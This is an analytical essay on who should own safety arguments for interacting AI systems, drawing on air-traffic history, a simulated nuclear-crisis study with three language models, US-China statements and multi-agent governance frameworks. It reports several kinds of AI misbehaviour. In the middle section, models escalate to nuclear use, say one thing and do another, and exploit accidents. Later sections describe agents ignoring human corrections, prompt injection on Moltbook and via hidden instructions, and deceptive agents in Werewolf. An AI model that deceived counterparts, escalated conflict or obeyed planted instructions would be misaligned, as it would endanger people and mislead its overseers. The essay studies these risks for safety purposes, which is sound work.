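German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite. The changes came in stages.

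| Date | Step | Time since the collision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | ICAO's stronger operating procedures for collision-avoidance systems take effect | 17 months |
| December 2004 | ICAO's European group asks for detailed provisions in the international rules of the air as well | 29 months |
| 2008 | Standards bodies publish TCAS version 7.1 | 6 years |
| March 2012 | The EU requires version 7.1 in new aircraft | Nearly 10 years |
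| December 2015 | Deadline for existing aircraft in European airspace | More than 13 years |

The stronger procedures prevent a conflict only if both crews obey them, but Version 7.1 also helps when one does not. The earlier software could reverse its advice during an encounter, but not reliably when the aircraft were very close in height and both climbing or both descending. The new version detects this and reverses the advice to the crew that is complying. At Überlingen, it would have told the Boeing's crew to climb.

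### The author was also close to the judges

EUROCONTROL had strong reasons to finish the programme on time. It expected the programme to save airlines about €3.9 billion a year, mostly through fewer delays and lower fuel use, and airlines pressed it to move quickly. The same organisation also had to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

The programme manager, Joe Sultana, told Parry that before the decision EUROCONTROL should have monitored combinations of operator and aircraft type accounting for 90% of flights. It did not, because some aircraft lacked the equipment and others did not fly over the stations often enough. "We went for a 'go' decision with not enough aircraft having been monitored," he said. Learmount reported in July 2001 that the final decision would wait until late September to allow more monitoring, but would not need to return to the council.

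The Safety Regulation Commission was supposed to provide a check, but Sultana (2012) recalls in *Ten years of RVSM* that his team drew up the safety case with colleagues in EUROCONTROL's own Safety Regulation Unit. Working with safety specialists probably improved the argument, but it also made the review less independent. The national representatives and ICAO were further removed from the work, though they relied heavily on EUROCONTROL for their evidence.

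The most persistent outside critic was Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University in Germany. He met the programme's managers for three hours in November 2002. In *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, he objected that their hazard analysis considered only pairs of aircraft, although one aircraft's avoidance manoeuvre could bring it into conflict with a third. He cited a chain reaction over Switzerland that had ended in a near miss. The managers said that another EUROCONTROL project had calculated the effect of collision-avoidance systems on risk, but he could not find the calculation in the documents they gave him, only simulations that used a few days of radar data.

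According to the 2003 New Scientist article *European airspace safety rules 'flawed'?*, EUROCONTROL replied that collision-avoidance systems had no bearing on the safety of the closer spacing. That was too sweeping, because when aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart, a pilot who climbs or descends to avoid one has less room before reaching the next. EUROCONTROL had prepared training on the subject, *ACAS II operations in the European RVSM environment* (2001), before the spacing changed.

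Ladkin also argued that confirming such a low collision rate from statistics would take 200 to 400 million flight hours, or 10 to 20 years of European traffic. This objection is weaker for altimeters, because EUROCONTROL could separately measure height errors and how often aircraft pass over one another, without waiting for collisions. The resulting estimate is still uncertain because very large errors are rare, but it is 85 times below the limit, which leaves a wide margin. The objection is much stronger for human error, where the higher estimate for 2004 was only 2.5 times below the overall target and rested on a few dozen reports.

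To its credit, EUROCONTROL set out most of these weaknesses in its own monitoring report. An organisation that both writes and judges a safety argument can be honest about its doubts. The greater danger is that it will go ahead despite them because it has promised to deliver the project.

### What an authority for AI agents could copy

Like an exchange, EUROCONTROL could enforce a common standard because aircraft at cruising height cannot avoid air traffic control. A marketplace for AI agents could do something similar by giving approved agents a mark that other agents check before dealing with them, and by giving agents without the mark fewer permissions.

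Measurement would be harder to copy for AI agents. Height error is a distance in feet, and EUROCONTROL could measure it without asking the maker how the altimeter worked. No comparable unit exists for an agent's tendency to escalate or collude. Even if an authority found one, it could not simply multiply the results for two agents, because agents, unlike altimeters, can provoke errors in each other.

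Suppose each of two agents starts a conflict in 1% of interactions. If they acted independently, both would turn hostile in 1 interaction in 10,000. But if each always retaliates, both turn hostile whenever either one starts a conflict, which happens in nearly 2% of interactions (1 − 0.99²). Testing the agents separately and assuming independence would therefore underestimate how often both turn hostile by a factor of about 200. An authority would have to observe the agents together, and repeat the tests with groups of three or more to catch chain reactions like the one over Switzerland.

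AI agents are in this respect more like pilots and controllers than like altimeters, and EUROCONTROL was least able to estimate the risk from human error. An authority could at least require agents to record their near misses automatically, rather than depend on voluntary reports as EUROCONTROL did.

The pace of change in AI would both hinder and help an authority that held the whole safety argument. EUROCONTROL could pool two years of measurements, on the assumption that altimeter errors stayed stable, because aircraft equipment changes slowly. AI agents change much faster, so old measurements might come from agents that no longer exist. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers could correct a dangerous response for every customer at once, while airlines had until 2015 to install the software that addressed the failure at Überlingen.

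An authority would also need a reviewer with no part in writing the safety case and no responsibility for launching the system on schedule. The reviewer should have its own access to the test data and the power to delay a launch. In Europe, such a reviewer could have insisted on monitoring the remaining aircraft before the new spacing began.

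## No authority above the deployers: models from three companies in a simulated nuclear crisis

EUROCONTROL could have unapproved aircraft kept out of the closer-spaced airspace. No organisation has comparable power over the AI systems that two rival states might use in a crisis. Each government deploys its own system, answers to no higher authority, and has strong reasons to hide how the system works.

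Two such systems could cause harm even if neither malfunctions. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine one state's agent attacking computer networks while another state's agent defends them. The attacker may learn that aggressive attacks gain more access, and the defender may learn that active defence works better than passive. Both agents would be getting better at their jobs, but the result may be a series of cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

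Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, put models from three companies in charge of hostile nuclear powers.

### Twenty-one crises

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. Payne invented the two states but based them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and State Beta had the larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a regime fighting for survival.

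On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and the quality of its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do. The two did not have to match.

Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score but showed the models only a description in words. Negative scores were concessions, and 0 meant returning to the starting position. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, began at 125, and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. Threats of strategic nuclear strikes began at 850, and full nuclear war scored 1,000.

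The side that made the higher-scoring move generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen move with a move one to three steps higher. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the more aggressive move.

### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

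At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appeared 14 times, including both sides of the one game it played against itself. The counts also cover levels that models reached by accident.

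| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 658 moves, even when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Threats did not work well, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

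### A deadline changed how GPT-5.2 behaved

Nine games had no deadline, and 12 had a time limit written into the scenario. The table shows wins against the other two models.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game to its rivals, which learned they could escalate safely against it. Its peak score per game had a median of 175. With a deadline, that median rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games.

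GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change. In a game limited to 12 turns, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

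In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances. A reviewer who had seen only those games would have had genuine evidence that it avoids them. A safety case built on that evidence would have failed as soon as somebody gave the model a time limit, which takes only a sentence in its instructions. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but still capable of it, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. OpenAI could address this part of the problem alone by testing its models with and without deadlines.

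### Two wars that neither side chose

Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, by turn 4. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose options scored 950 and 725, and accidents raised them to 1,000, the score for full nuclear war. Payne attributes these two cases to accidents in the main text, but a few footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices.

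GPT-5.2 had described the second of these moves as "strictly limited to military targets". A safety case could truthfully include the claim that GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war in 14 appearances, even though two of those appearances ended in full nuclear war.

Accidents happened in 86% of the games, roughly as expected from the rules. If each nuclear-level move has a 10% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one in 20 such moves is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A safety case for a system like this should therefore consider moves a few steps above those the system usually makes.

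It should also consider how the other side will interpret an accident. In the simulation, the opponent could not tell an accident from an attack, and the models sometimes took advantage of this. After an accident of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity.

### The same crisis with different opponents

Three games used the alliance scenario with different pairs of models.

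| Pair | Highest score reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |

If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.2 only against copies of itself, it would have reported a tense but non-nuclear stalemate. Against Claude, the same scenario led to the use of nuclear weapons. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have prevented this by retraining the other's model. Each row is a single game, so the exact scores mean little, but a developer cannot assume that its own model's behaviour determines the outcome.

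Neither side could rely on what the other announced. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, between 200 and 500 on the scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and above 500 it did so 60% of the time. In safety-case terms, Claude's announcements looked like guarantees, but an opponent that learned early in a crisis to assume Claude would honour them would have been badly wrong later.

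### How far to trust a game

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence. The games covered at most half of the 42 possible combinations of scenario and pair of models. Claude never reached full nuclear war in 14 appearances, but its true rate under these conditions could plausibly be as high as 19%, so the result can't support a safety case about catastrophe. The deadline effect is better supported. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one, excluding its game against itself. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

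The rules are a bigger problem. The more aggressive move generally gained territory, so a concession usually lost it. Full nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a model could start one and win. Real leaders who did this would expect to lose their own cities. The high rate of nuclear use and the absence of concessions may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

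The instructions also encouraged boldness. Payne described State Beta's leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and in one scenario warned the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its distinct habits in each role.

The three models are no longer new, and their successors may behave differently. In Anthropic's turf war experiment, Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce, while older Claude models often kept fighting. Payne writes that some follow-up work with larger tournaments and newer models has already begun. The earlier research that Payne reviews had similar findings. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict games. Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated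 crisis between the United States and China.

These objections rule out using Payne's percentages to predict a real crisis, but they don't explain why, under the same rules, different models behaved so differently, or why one model's behaviour changed so much with conditions. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for whole games even though the scoring penalised restraint. A safety case for a military system would therefore need evidence about the specific opponent and kind of crisis, both of which are hard to know in advance.

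Payne says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. A model that misreads an opponent's restraint, as Claude and Gemini did, could mislead a human leader even if it controls no weapons.

### Who could be required to make the argument

The developer could try to limit the danger through terms of use that forbid certain military purposes, and stop supplying customers that break them. But terms can change, as when OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024, and a developer may be unable to see what happens on a classified network. Even a customer that obeyed every term could deploy the model against an opponent whose developer had made no such agreement. Terms of use also govern only what a customer may do with a model, so they don't show that the model will behave safely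 in a crisis.

The armed force that deploys the system is better placed than the developer to own the safety case, because it writes the instructions, decides who must approve an action, and knows more about likely opponents. It may also have a formal duty to review new weapons. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but it has its own policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Defense Department Directive 3000.09.

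The January 2023 version of the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents that adapt to it.

That last requirement is closer to an argument about interaction than anything in the AI companies' frameworks. A tester could meet part of it by having one model play the enemy. But the requirement is that the weapon will work despite the enemy's countermeasures. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 did best when it escalated most, so a test of military effectiveness might have favoured the more dangerous behaviour.

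The directive also covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. A language model that advises a general on which threat to make is not a weapon, and the two network agents in the SIPRI essay would also fall outside the directive. An armed force could extend the same kind of review to these systems, but it would still be arguing to its own superiors that the system serves its own country, and nobody in that process would represent the other side's population.

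### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Only an agreement between states could give both armed forces a shared duty. The United States and China moved slightly toward such an agreement in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | What was said or agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 24 | President Xi Jinping tells President Trump that AI must remain under human control | China's written account |
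| September 25–26 | The two countries will hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents | Separate written statements by both governments |
| September 26 | The two armed forces will strengthen crisis communications through a memorandum that has yet to be signed | China's written account |
| November 19 | Xi calls for cooperation to keep AI under human control | Written account by China's state news agency |
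| November 20 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Television interview with an American official |

The first entry comes from *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The incident channel is the firmest commitment, because both governments described it in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal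 AI agreement.

The military memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because a crisis between armed forces might begin before anyone knew that AI was involved. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the one-page Chinese statement that mentions the memorandum gives few details.

The commitment on human control is weaker. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The report relies on that interview and cites no written agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but that sentence does not mention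 military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Bessent's own wording also varied. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which is a much narrower promise than one about any military decision. Crises can grow through small steps, and the narrower promise would let AI systems put forces on alert or answer a cyberattack by themselves. People might then take over only when the remaining choices were bad.

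Even the broader promise would not be a safety case. A human who must approve each move could still accept the advice of a model that predicts the enemy will back down. The promise leaves the decision to a human, but nobody has to show that two such decision-makers, each advised by an AI, will avoid a war that neither wants.

A stronger arrangement looks unlikely soon. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

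### Why neither side can check the other's argument

If the American and Chinese militaries each wrote a safety case anyway, each would have to make assumptions about how the other's systems respond to a threat. To check those assumptions, each would need the other's models, instructions, test results and rules for human approval. A military would be very reluctant to share these with a rival, which could use them to predict its moves or deceive its systems.

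In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents predicted that it would hold back, and they escalated. A state that proved its system was restrained might likewise encourage its rival to escalate. Each government therefore has a reason to withhold the evidence that the other needs for a sound safety case, even though secrecy might lead its rival to prepare for the worst.

AI models would also be harder to inspect than older weapons. During the Cold War, each superpower could count many of the other's missile silos from satellite images, much as EUROCONTROL could measure an aircraft's height from the ground without the maker's help. Software cannot be observed this way, and even an inspector who had seen the model might learn little, since new instructions could change its behaviour the same day.

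The incident channel could help with accidents, because a government could use it to tell its rival that a move was unintended. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. The rival would want proof, such as the system's records, but those would probably be secret too. The message would also have to arrive before the other side responded, which may be impossible if automated systems are exchanging cyberattacks within seconds.

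Some testing is possible without revealing secrets. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. They proposed secure, neutral test environments and suggested that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, could help coordinate them. American and Chinese researchers could use these environments to run commercial models from both countries through simulated crises, vary the deadlines and accidents, and publish the results.

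Such tests could identify conditions that make many models escalate, such as a fixed deadline or an accident that the other side cannot recognise as one, although they would not cover the systems the two armed forces use. Each government could then remove those conditions from its own procedures, for example by never giving an AI adviser a final date for victory. It could do this without trusting its rival or revealing anything about its own systems. Even then, neither armed force would be required to argue that the two sides' systems would not drive each other towards war.

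## Shared ownership: Australia's three-tier framework and safety arguments joined by contract

Several parties can each own part of a safety argument, as trading firms and exchanges do, without anyone checking whether the parts fit together. To share ownership properly, the parties need to know who can act on which risk. The Australian government published a detailed attempt to set this out in August 2026. The parties also need a way to join arguments written by different organisations. Safety engineers have worked on this for more than twenty years, mostly for machines much simpler than AI agents.

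### Three settings

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI agents into settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. An organisation changes setting by choosing where to use its agents, however capable they are.

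| Setting | Who governs | Who can act on an interaction harm |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared rules and systems for what passes between them |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | Each organisation for its own agents, and volunteers who build shared systems |

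With singular governance, one organisation can inspect, test and stop everything, but the agents can still fail as a group. The government's summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), describes a public experiment in which one agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. The organisation running such a group could make agents pass information in a fixed format, or return them all to an earlier state. It would also be the obvious owner of the safety case.

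Federated governance has two layers. The first is an agreement that binds the organisations and can define terms, require joint tests and set out how to resolve disputes. The second is shared infrastructure that checks the agents' identities, enforces message formats, keeps records and monitors the whole population of agents. The participants can write the rules together, or a mediator such as a marketplace can set them.

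Record-keeping needs more than one layer. Each organisation normally logs only its own agents, so after an accident nobody can follow the chain of events from one company to the next. Reid and colleagues describe a shared log in which each participant cryptographically signs the part about its own agents. The signature commits the participant to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. The woman who lost her photographs would have had signed records from all three companies if the agreement had obliged them to keep and share them.

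Joint testing has the same two layers. The agreement can require everyone to test their agents in a shared environment, which the framework's operator provides. Without that environment, an organisation has to simulate the other organisations' agents, perhaps with copies of its own, as Anthropic did in the turf war.

Some controls also must be compulsory, since sellers that profit from their agents' collusion have little reason to look for it. Reid and colleagues propose that a marketplace watch for synchronised price changes and suspend the agents involved. This could work faster than competition law, since a marketplace can enforce its own rules without proving that the sellers agreed to anything. But honest competitors' prices also move together, so the marketplace would need a further test, such as the forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used.

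In an open environment, an organisation can either give its agent a narrow task and few tools and treat every counterpart as hostile, or let a more capable agent deal with any counterpart that follows the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance. It depends on identity registers and reputation systems that mostly do not exist yet. Such systems are further along in payments, where Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent is making a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

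An agent can also leave a governed setting mid-task. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel, through which an attacker then sent it messages. A safety case that relied on a marketplace's rules would stop applying at that moment, and the agent's owner might not notice.

### Moltbook: many owners and no common rules

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and read each other's posts. Thousands of people connected agents to it in early 2026. Each owner controlled their own agents, and the owners had no agreement on how the agents should treat each other.

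Reid and colleagues cite two investigations of the site. In January 2026, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to obey. One participant published 60 duplicate posts of this kind. A separate disclosure showed that anyone could edit any existing post without logging in. A stranger could therefore change a post after an agent's owner had checked it and found it harmless, but before the agent read it.

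In the other investigation, the security firm Wiz looked at who was behind the agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but Wiz could identify only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. People may have good reasons to run several agents, but one person can also use many identities to fake popularity or agreement, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If an agent trusts a post because 88 others endorsed it, all 88 might belong to the same person.

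Each owner could have limited the damage by giving their agent few permissions and making it treat posts as information, never as commands. Moltbook's operator could presumably have required a login for edits and limited the number of agents per person. The operator therefore had power over the place where the agents met, but it had no duty to argue that they would be safe there and no control over what an agent did elsewhere after reading a malicious post.

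### Four gaps that no existing actor can fill

Reid and colleagues identify several problems beyond the reach of any organisation that uses agents, and in places beyond any voluntary group:

- Nobody has the standing to issue and revoke identities for all the agents on the internet.
- No single operator can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms.
- Organisations discover many failures internally and do not share what they learn.
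- Some harms result from many individually reasonable actions, so there is no decisive contributor for a victim to sue.

The first three look solvable if someone pays for the work or passes a law. The technical standards for agent identities already exist, but there is no issuer that everybody trusts. Let's Encrypt largely solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but none has taken this on. An operator that ordered a halt across platforms would also need legal protection, since a mistaken halt could cost other businesses a lot of money.

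The fourth gap is different because the harm has no culprit for an institution to find, however good its records are. A safety argument made beforehand can still cover such a harm, because it can address the combination of actions without blaming any of them.

The framework is a limited guide to ownership. Reid and colleagues ask who is able to act and deliberately make no policy recommendations about who should be required to. They also assume that owners obey the rules they accept, and they leave out dealings between two consumers' personal agents.

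### Safety cases as contracts

Engineers can join separate safety cases by treating each one as a contract that states what a system needs from everything around it (the assumption) and what the system delivers if those needs are met (the guarantee).

Call the first system's assumption *A*₁ and its guarantee *G*₁, and the second system's *A*₂ and *G*₂. The first case shows that *G*₁ holds whenever *A*₁ does, and the second shows the same for *G*₂ and *A*₂. To join them, someone has to show two more things:

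1. *G*₂, together with known facts about the surroundings, is enough to make *A*₁ true.
2. *G*₁, together with the same facts, is enough to make *A*₂ true.

With more systems, each assumption must be covered by guarantees from one or more of the others, and those guarantees must be at least as strong as the assumption. If one agent assumes a reply within a minute and the other guarantees one only within ten, their contracts are incompatible.

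Computer scientists developed this kind of reasoning in the early 1980s for programs that run at the same time and can interfere with each other. Safety engineers adopted it when aircraft makers began to run several suppliers' programs on one computer. In a modular safety case, each supplier argues for the safety of its own program, and a separate contract records which claim in one argument supports which assumption in another. When a supplier replaces its program, engineers can recheck that program's argument and contracts and leave the rest alone.

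Modular safety cases still assume that somebody knows all the modules in advance. Around 2010, Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany adapted the method for machines that are first connected in the field. One of their examples was a tractor pulling another company's baler, which can control the tractor's speed.

They proposed conditional safety certificates. Engineers make the whole safety argument in advance, analysing each machine and giving it several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions. Some conditions concern the other machine, and others are facts that sensors can check on the spot. When a farmer connects the two machines, their software only has to compare what each one needs with what the other offers and select the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold. If the tractor isn't guaranteed to respond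 reliably to the baler's commands, the baler doesn't get control of the tractor and the farmer drives.

### A bakery, a mill and a marketplace

Suppose a bakery's agent buys flour from a mill's agent on an online marketplace. All three businesses write down their assumptions, and the marketplace looks for a guarantee to cover each one.

| Assumption | Who makes it | Who covers it, and how |
|---|---|---|
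| The mill's agent has authority to sell | Bakery | The marketplace checks both agents' authority just before each contract |
| The bakery will pay | Mill | The bakery deposits the money before signing |
| "Delivered by Friday" means the same to both agents | Bakery and mill | The marketplace defines every term in its message format |
| Incoming messages contain no hidden instructions | Bakery and mill | Each agent sends only numbers, dates and terms from a fixed list |
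| The agents stop when the marketplace halts trading | Marketplace | The bakery and the mill each guarantee it |
| Last week's average price reflects supply and demand | Bakery and mill | Nobody |

The deposit is a simple example of what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls a commitment device, a mechanism that enforces promises between agents. Because of the deposit, the mill doesn't have to trust the bakery's agent.

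The last row matters because both agents use the average to decide what is reasonable. The mill's agent asks for 5% more than last week's average, and the bakery's agent accepts anything up to 10% more. The marketplace guarantees that it calculates the average correctly from completed sales, but not that the average reflects what flour is worth. If most other traders use similar rules, the average rises 5% each week. A price of €400 a tonne rises to about €511 after five weeks and €652 after ten, even though there is no shortage of flour and every guarantee still holds.

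The cause is the same as in the case of the two booksellers, but here the gap is visible on paper before anyone trades. The bakery could fill it by setting a fixed ceiling, the mill by basing its price on its costs, or the marketplace by guaranteeing to halt trading if the average rose more than 15% in a month. At 5% a week, that halt would come in the third week, with flour at about €463.

The table helps only because somebody included the last row. Matching assumptions to guarantees finds gaps only among the assumptions that someone has stated. Joint tests can help find the unstated ones. If the marketplace ran many of its users' agents together for a few simulated weeks and updated the average each week, the price would start climbing and someone would ask why.

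### Where joined arguments break down

A set of contracts can include a guarantee for every assumption without proving that any of the assumptions hold. Suppose the bakery guarantees that its agent will bargain honestly if the mill's agent does, and the mill guarantees that its agent will bargain honestly if the bakery's does. Both agents could lie from the first message without either business breaking its promise.

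The usual repair is to order the promises in time. Each agent guarantees an honest first message whatever happens, and an honest message at every later step if the other agent has been honest so far. Both first messages are then honest, so both second messages are, and so on for the whole negotiation. But if an accidentally garbled figure looks like a lie, the promises no longer bind either agent, and each may treat the other's next move as confirmation of dishonesty. A safer contract would also require the agents to check suspicious messages with the marketplace and return to honest bargaining once it had explained the error.

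Conditional certificates were meant for systems that **choose their counterparts while running**, but AI agents are harder to certify than farm machinery. A tractor and a baler need to agree on a short list of quantities, such as speed. An agent may need a service that no certificate describes, from a company that has never heard of the scheme. In an open environment, it may also meet a forged certificate or a genuine one used by an impostor.

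An agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for a certificate. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf in which agents playing the hidden deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players. An agent that meets a stranger without a certificate should therefore refuse the deal or limit how much it could lose, which will sometimes mean missing a good offer from an honest business.

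A change to a model can immediately invalidate its certificate, so a useful certificate would have to name the model's version, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changed. Even a small change to the instructions might matter, as the effect of deadlines in Payne's simulated nuclear crises suggests. Short-lived certificates reduce the problem, but Reid and colleagues point out that frequent renewal does not suit long-running agents.

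An agent can rely on a guarantee that has expired even if the agent itself has not changed. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent has authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the supplier has no way of knowing that the limit has changed. In the bakery example, the marketplace avoids this problem by checking authority just before each contract. A cooling-off period would give the owner another chance to cancel.

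**Probabilistic guarantees** weaken as they accumulate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches a probability to each contract and applies the idea to three layers of protection inside a single agent. The first layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions and the rules, the second checks that the agent has approval to act in its surroundings, and the third controls how it carries out the plan. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

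If each guarantee holds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have held, all three hold 0.99³ of the time, or about 97%. If the designers know that each guarantee fails 1% of the time but not whether the failures are connected, they can add the failure rates to get the worst case. The table shows both calculations for longer lists of guarantees.

| Guarantees, each 99% reliable | Chance that all hold if failures are independent | Chance that all hold in the worst case |
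|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% |

A marketplace with a short list of guarantees could accept a 3% failure rate for small purchases, but in about 30 of every 1,000 contracts, something the parties relied on would be untrue.

The 99% figure is also hard to establish. Bensalem and colleagues describe extending their method to several agents as an open problem. A guarantee that held in 99% of tests against cooperative agents may fail far more often against an agent that searches for the remaining 1% of cases.

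Because of these weaknesses, the method is most useful inside a marketplace or a similar federated setting, where the operator can set the vocabulary, check the certificates, require notice of changes and measure how often each guarantee fails among its own users.

### Who would do what under other proposals

In May 2026 Singapore brought together AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups to agree on priorities for AI safety. The participants also set out how to divide the work of managing AI agents. Model developers would report material changes to their models, which would trigger a new check of an agent's credentials. Agent developers would build the logs and the controls for stopping an agent. Deployers would set limits suited to their own use, cloud platforms would supply isolated environments for running agents, and independent evaluators would test the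 agents.

This division is sensible for a single agent, and it names a default owner for some shared duties. For example, whoever coordinates a group of agents has to keep their records consistent across company boundaries. But for stability among many agents, designing controls for the whole system and testing across deployments are shared responsibilities with no default owner. The rule about records would not help when a buyer's agent meets a seller's, because nobody coordinates them.

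The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from September 2026, came out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It proposes five kinds of action:

- **Identify:** give agents standard identities and keep registers of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight or collude.
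- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward careful behaviour.

The list covers most of the evidence a joint safety case would need but is less definite about who should produce it. A follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still treated who should be responsible as a question for discussion.

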